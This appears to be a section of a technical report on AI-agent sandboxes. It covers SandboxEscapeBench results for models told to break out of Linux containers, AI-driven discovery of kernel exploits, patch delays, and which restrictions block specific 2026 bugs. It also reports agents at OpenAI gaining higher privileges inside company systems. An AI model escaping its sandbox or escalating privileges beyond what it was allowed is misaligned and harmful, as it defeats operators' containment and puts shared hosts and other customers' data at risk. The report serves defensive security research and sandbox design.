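| Program speed | File reads under gVisor | 20–40% slower | Healthcare agents, 2026 | *Caging the Agents*, operator's estimate |
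| Program speed | io_uring against libaio | 1.06 times as fast; 2.05 after a redesign | Buffer manager, EPYC 9654P, 2025 | Jasny and colleagues, research |
| Startup | Sandlock | 5 ms added | `/bin/echo`, 2026 | Wang and Zheng, maker |
| Startup | Docker | About 260 ms | `/bin/echo`, 2026 | Wang and Zheng, maker of a competing tool |
| Startup | Firecracker | Under 125 ms | Boot to customer's code, 2020 | Agache and colleagues, maker |
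| Startup | Podman and Claude Code | 31–48% of the task | Large images, Core Ultra 9 285K, 2026 | Zheng and colleagues, research |
| Memory | Firecracker's monitor | Under 5 MB | Without the guest, 2020 | Agache and colleagues, maker |
| Memory | Claude Code and its tools | 185 MB at rest, up to 4 GB at peak | 144 repair tasks, 2026 | Zheng and colleagues, research |
| Sandboxes per machine | Containers and microVMs | Up to 3,200 and up to 800 | DeepSeek's clusters, 2026 | Huang and colleagues, operator only |
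| Share of cost | Processors and memory | 16.4–74.2% of the bill | Three OpenAI models, Terminal-Bench 4.0, 2026 | Li and colleagues, research |

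## How containment holds up against capable models and newly found kernel bugs

Adding a second kernel makes sense only if agents can break through the first one. Researchers have measured how often models escape from containers with known weaknesses. In 2026, AI tools began finding new kernel bugs faster than Linux distributions shipped the fixes.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, published the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 and have since updated it. In each trial, a model gets a shell in a Linux container and has to read a file on the host. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still inside another sandbox. The trial succeeds only if the model submits the exact text of the file. The researchers tell the model to escape, but not which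 weakness the container has.

Each of the 18 tasks has a known weakness built into it. Four tasks concern orchestration software (here Kubernetes), which manages containers across machines. Eight concern the container's settings and the programs that run it, and six concern the kernel. Eight of the 18 depend on a mistake by the operator, such as giving the container access to the Docker service, a writable host directory or CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The other ten use published vulnerabilities with CVE numbers from 2016 to 2024, including Dirty COW and the runc flaw CVE-2024-21626.

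A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, mainly by how long a professional would need to solve it, which ranged from under ten minutes to two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed, never differing by more than two points. Each model had five trials per task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per trial in the original runs.

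### Results

The table shows how often four of the models escaped, according to the paper's full results.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 14% | 0% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | 52% | 49% | 64% | 84% |
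| Tokens per trial | | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100 million | 100 million |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded in about half of all trials. The paper's main text reports a 40% success rate for both models at level 3 and no successes at levels 4 and 5, but the full results show two successful trials by Opus 4.5 on one level-5 task.

This discrepancy partly explains the confusion over Opus 4.5's overall score. If it solved all six of the easiest tasks and 40% of the seven at level 3, its score is (6 + 0.4 × 7) / 18, or 49%, the figure in the main text. Counting the level-5 successes raises it to about 52%. Elsewhere the paper gives 56%, which matches neither calculation.

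Small models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of trials and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. But a low score doesn't always mean a model lacks the skill. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, about half the older GPT-5's score, and in 92% of its failures it stopped trying before its tokens ran out.

Marchand and colleagues also repeated the tasks with a hint that named the weakness. Opus 4.5 then solved roughly twice as many of the hard tasks, while GPT-5 improved little when it had a large token budget. For some models, then, finding the weakness is much of the difficulty, and a published security advisory for a bug the operator hasn't patched could give them the same kind of hint.

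### The later runs

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five trials. Marchand and colleagues compare this 100% with the 56% for Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier. This exaggerates the gain, because the 56% is the share of trials that succeeded, which was 84% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also had 40 times as many tokens per trial, and success in the original runs rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. The newer models are clearly better at escaping, but part of the difference comes from the larger budget.

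In the longer runs, models also sometimes crashed the container or the whole virtual machine while trying an exploit, and then could not issue further commands. Marchand and colleagues counted these trials as failures, reasoning that a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's session. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures involved a crash, as did 47% to 65% of the failures of three other new models. With more careful attempts, these models might therefore have escaped more often than their scores indicate.

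The crashes are a useful warning sign for an operator if someone acts on them. Mythos Preview failed one level-4 task in three of five trials. At that rate, a model that gets five independent attempts has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. A system that automatically restarts a crashed container and lets the agent continue provides those attempts. In 18 of the 75 identified crashes, the virtual machine stopped responding. On a shared host, such a crash would also take down everyone else's work.

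### What the benchmark did not test

An operator could have prevented all of these escapes by choosing a safer setting or installing an existing fix. Some kernel tasks used Linux 4.4 and 4.8, both from 2016, and at least one ran without a seccomp filter. Nothing monitored the agents while they worked. Marchand and colleagues did not test a patched container with Docker's default restrictions, and they warn against reading the scores as the likelihood of a break-in on a defended system.

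Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that no model found a new flaw during the original tests. The public tasks were not designed to require one, and the AI Security Institute keeps a private set for its own use.

Still, the conditions are plausible. During development, models found four unintended ways out. Two relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine, and two on other known bugs in the same old kernels. A developer who sets up an agent quickly could overlook such things too, since specialists building a test environment did. SecurityWeek reported that in July 2026, agents at OpenAI adapted a public exploit for the known kernel bug CVE-2026-53362 and gained higher privileges within the company's systems.

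### AI tools that find new kernel bugs

A patched, well-configured container is still exposed to kernel bugs that nobody has reported, and language models can help find them. In 2025, Heelan found one in the kernel's file-sharing server using OpenAI's o3 model without any tools or agent software, as described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*.

By 2026, AI tools were commonly finding Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Nebula Security's AI tool VEGA discovered GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), a use-after-free bug that had been in Linux since 2011. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that an ordinary user could exploit it to become root in about five seconds, with a 97% success rate. Another AI tool, Xint Code, found the Copy Fail bug in roughly an hour, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. Anthropic says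 Mythos Preview produced local privilege escalation exploits for Linux without human help.

OpenAI has reported the largest search so far. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the company's security team ran an unreleased model on the latest kernel in mid-October:

1. One group of agents selected the security-relevant code that low-privileged users can reach, about 7% of the kernel.
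2. A second group searched that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each bug in an isolated virtual machine, and succeeded with 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
4. The last group attacked machines with a distribution's standard protections switched on. It produced 1,169 working root exploits, which used 948 distinct vulnerabilities.

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per vulnerability. The hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this type.

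These are OpenAI's own figures, and the cost covers only the use of the model, not the security researchers who review each finding. The agents' reports also needed checking. In an early run they claimed 200 successes, but 20 of those exploits had used a different unknown bug from the one assigned. (They still got root.)

OpenAI attacked a desktop system from an ordinary account, without a container or its seccomp filter. This matters for agent sandboxes because some of the 948 bugs are probably in code that Docker's default settings make unreachable. OpenAI's count doesn't show how many.

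In a second, smaller run, the same system attacked a version of Google's kernelCTF with a hardened kernel and a reduced attack surface. It produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, only a quarter more than on the desktop. The hardening did not prevent root exploits, but the run may have found only the easiest bugs, so the price of further exploits could rise quickly. For comparison, kernelCTF had accepted 26 previously unknown root exploits in 2026 from human and AI-assisted researchers combined.

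### Why the CVE count misleads

Cybernews reports that the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 published Linux kernel vulnerabilities between January and September 2026, more than 20 a day. Depthfirst calls the increase "staggering", but the count is a poor measure of how many of these bugs an agent could use.

The kernel's developers assign a CVE to almost any bug fix that might affect security, because they think nearly every kernel flaw could be exploitable. They don't first confirm that the bug can be exploited. Many CVEs concern drivers for hardware that a given server lacks, or faults that can only crash the machine. The number of CVEs also rises when developers fix more old bugs, which makes the kernel safer.

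OpenAI's count of 948 vulnerabilities is a better measure of danger than the number of CVEs because each vulnerability came with a working exploit, though on one type of system. The volume of CVEs also causes harm, because distributions have to work out which few of the thousands need urgent attention. Copy Fail reached them as one more entry in that list.

### The wait for a fix

Most servers don't run the newest kernel. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux keep an older version and copy selected fixes into it, which is called backporting. This keeps systems stable, but anyone can read the original fix and work out what was wrong before the distribution releases its backport.

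CVE-2026-80521 is a use-after-free in the kernel's Unix socket code. Kernel developers fixed it on 6 August 2026. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported on 23 September, 48 days later, that Ubuntu had not released the fix for any of its three affected long-term versions. By then, Depthfirst had published an exploit that could escape from a container and gain root on the host.

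Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, wrote in June that it relies on rapid patching and several layers of defence. Sandecki (2026) acknowledged in *Beyond Mythos* that AI changes both the number of vulnerabilities and how quickly they are found. The September case suggests that the company had not yet caught up with these changes.

GhostLock had a longer gap between the fix and the public exploit. According to Private DevOps, developers fixed it in May, and Nebula Security published a working exploit in July. Operators were safe if they updated in between instead of waiting for news of the exploit. In another case, described in Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public*, a root exploit became public before the bug had a CVE number or a fix. The company TuxCare got it to work on current versions of AlmaLinux, Debian and Ubuntu.

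AI-driven searches add to the queue of kernel bugs waiting to be fixed. Ten days after OpenAI's October run began, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities in the main kernel and were preparing patches for 43 more, while 299 were already under public discussion. OpenAI sent the most serious reports first, at the kernel community's suggestion, so the small number of fixes partly reflects deliberate pacing. OpenAI's researchers conclude that on an outdated system, a low-privileged account should count as "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker. This applies to an AI agent's shell, which is a low-privileged account.

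### Which restrictions would have blocked nine recent bugs

Because fixes arrive late, it matters whether existing restrictions keep a process from reaching the faulty code. The table covers nine bugs from 2026. The last two columns are mostly inferred from the interface each bug requires, and nobody appears to have tested every combination.

| Bug | What the attacker's process needs | Enough to block it | Not enough |
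|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | An AF_ALG socket | Refusing AF_ALG sockets | Dropping capabilities, Landlock |
| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500) | Kernel modules for the IPsec or RxRPC network protocols | Keeping both modules from loading | Blocking only one of them |
| pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331) | CAP_NET_ADMIN, at least in its own namespace | Withholding the capability and refusing user namespaces | Dropping capabilities alone |
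| OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531) | Open vSwitch, probably with CAP_NET_ADMIN in its own namespace | Withholding the capability and refusing user namespaces | Dropping capabilities alone |
| SMC-D (CVE-2026-72018) | System-wide CAP_NET_ADMIN | Withholding the capability | Refusing user namespaces alone |
| ptrace access check (CVE-2026-46333) | `pidfd_getfd`, in the published exploits | Refusing that call, or Yama at value 2 | Refusing only `ptrace`, or Yama at value 1 |
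| GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) | The `futex` call | Possibly refusing some of its operations | Docker's default filter, dropping capabilities, Landlock |
| Unix sockets (CVE-2026-80521) | A Unix socket | Refusing Unix sockets | Docker's default filter, dropping capabilities |
| UDP fragments (CVE-2026-53362) | A UDP socket, probably over IPv6 | Probably refusing such sockets | Docker's default filter, dropping capabilities |

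daily.dev explains that Dirty Frag combines two flaws so that each works on systems where the other fails, which is why an operator has to block both modules. OVSwrap is a flaw in Open vSwitch, the kernel's software network switch. Gayathri G (2026), in *CVE-2026-64531*, notes that an attacker needs neither an existing switch nor CAP_NET_ADMIN on the host, which points to a user namespace as the source of the privilege. For CVE-2026-53362, Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* cites research that traces the fault to the way the kernel splits UDP data into fragments.

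Docker's defaults would have blocked four of the nine bugs: pedit COW, OVSwrap, SMC-D and the ptrace flaw. They would have left four open: GhostLock, the two socket bugs and, until Docker added a rule against it, Copy Fail. It is unclear whether they would have blocked Dirty Frag. These bugs made the news, so the proportion may not hold for kernel bugs in general.

Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and the blocked bugs all require something that few programs use. GhostLock and the two socket bugs are reachable through interfaces that ordinary software needs all the time. Operators can't block `futex` entirely, because nearly every multithreaded program depends on it. Claude Code's sandbox does stop commands from creating Unix sockets, which would probably have kept them from reaching CVE-2026-80521.

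A second kernel would probably have protected the host from all nine bugs, since an attacker has to make system calls to reach them. gVisor's Sentry does make `futex` calls to the host, so an attacker who had already taken over the Sentry might reach GhostLock. PwnEscape, by contrast, needed only packets from a guest.

The software that enforces restrictions can also contain bugs. Vandor (2026), in *CrackArmor Is a Boundary Problem, Not Just an AppArmor Bug*, discusses a set of flaws that Qualys found in AppArmor. According to Ubuntu's advisory, the possible effects of these flaws include exposing kernel memory and removing security controls.

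### Are containers still a security boundary?

Depthfirst responded with a report titled "Containers are no longer a security boundary," according to Cybernews. The company argues that AI has destroyed the basis for the industry's long reliance on the kernel to separate workloads, and it recommends that administrators move untrusted code to microVMs such as Firecracker. Depthfirst sells AI-based security services, so it benefits from alarm, but Marchand and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own tests. They advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

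The argument for hardened containers is that an attacker usually needs several steps, and any layer can block one of them. Red Hat tested this with Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), another page cache bug. Its engineers weakened several of a container's security layers at once, and SELinux still blocked the final step to root. They consider a system's ability to withstand the next vulnerability more important than patching any single CVE.

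Red Hat's (2026) test of the Copy Fail exploit supports this only in part. It ran the exploit in a container on OpenShift, its Kubernetes platform, and concluded that default controls probably don't stop it, although layered defences still help. Like Landlock, SELinux offers little protection against an exploit that can change arbitrary kernel memory.

Engineers have always known that containers isolate less well than virtual machines, though not by how much. *Do Containers Still Contain?* argues that escapes now take less effort. Writing a container exploit used to require a skilled specialist and a lot of time, which limited how often anyone did it. Attackers can now use language models to write exploits for bugs that other language models found.

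The most convincing account is that a boundary protects only what is worth less to an attacker than the cost of crossing it, which explains why the same container can be adequate in one place and not in another. If the price of a new root exploit falls from tens of thousands of dollars to thousands, some containers that were not worth attacking become worth attacking. A hardened container on a patched host still stops a careless agent or one that follows a simple malicious instruction, but it is a poor choice as the only barrier between hostile code and other customers' data.

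Virtual machines have bugs as well. The engineer Ed Woodruff, quoted by Cybernews, points out that Hyunwoo Kim alone has found four vulnerabilities in KVM, but he thinks the rest of the Linux kernel contains orders of magnitude more.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove network access and other privileges that the workload doesn't need. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its guidance, ordinary container software generally doesn't provide a strong enough boundary by itself, because the shared kernel enforces the separation. Red Hat's comparison of OpenShell and virtual machines supports adding the inner layer, since the virtual machine alone let the secrets out. The centre's guidance dates from 2022 and 2024, before AI tools were finding kernel bugs by the hundred.
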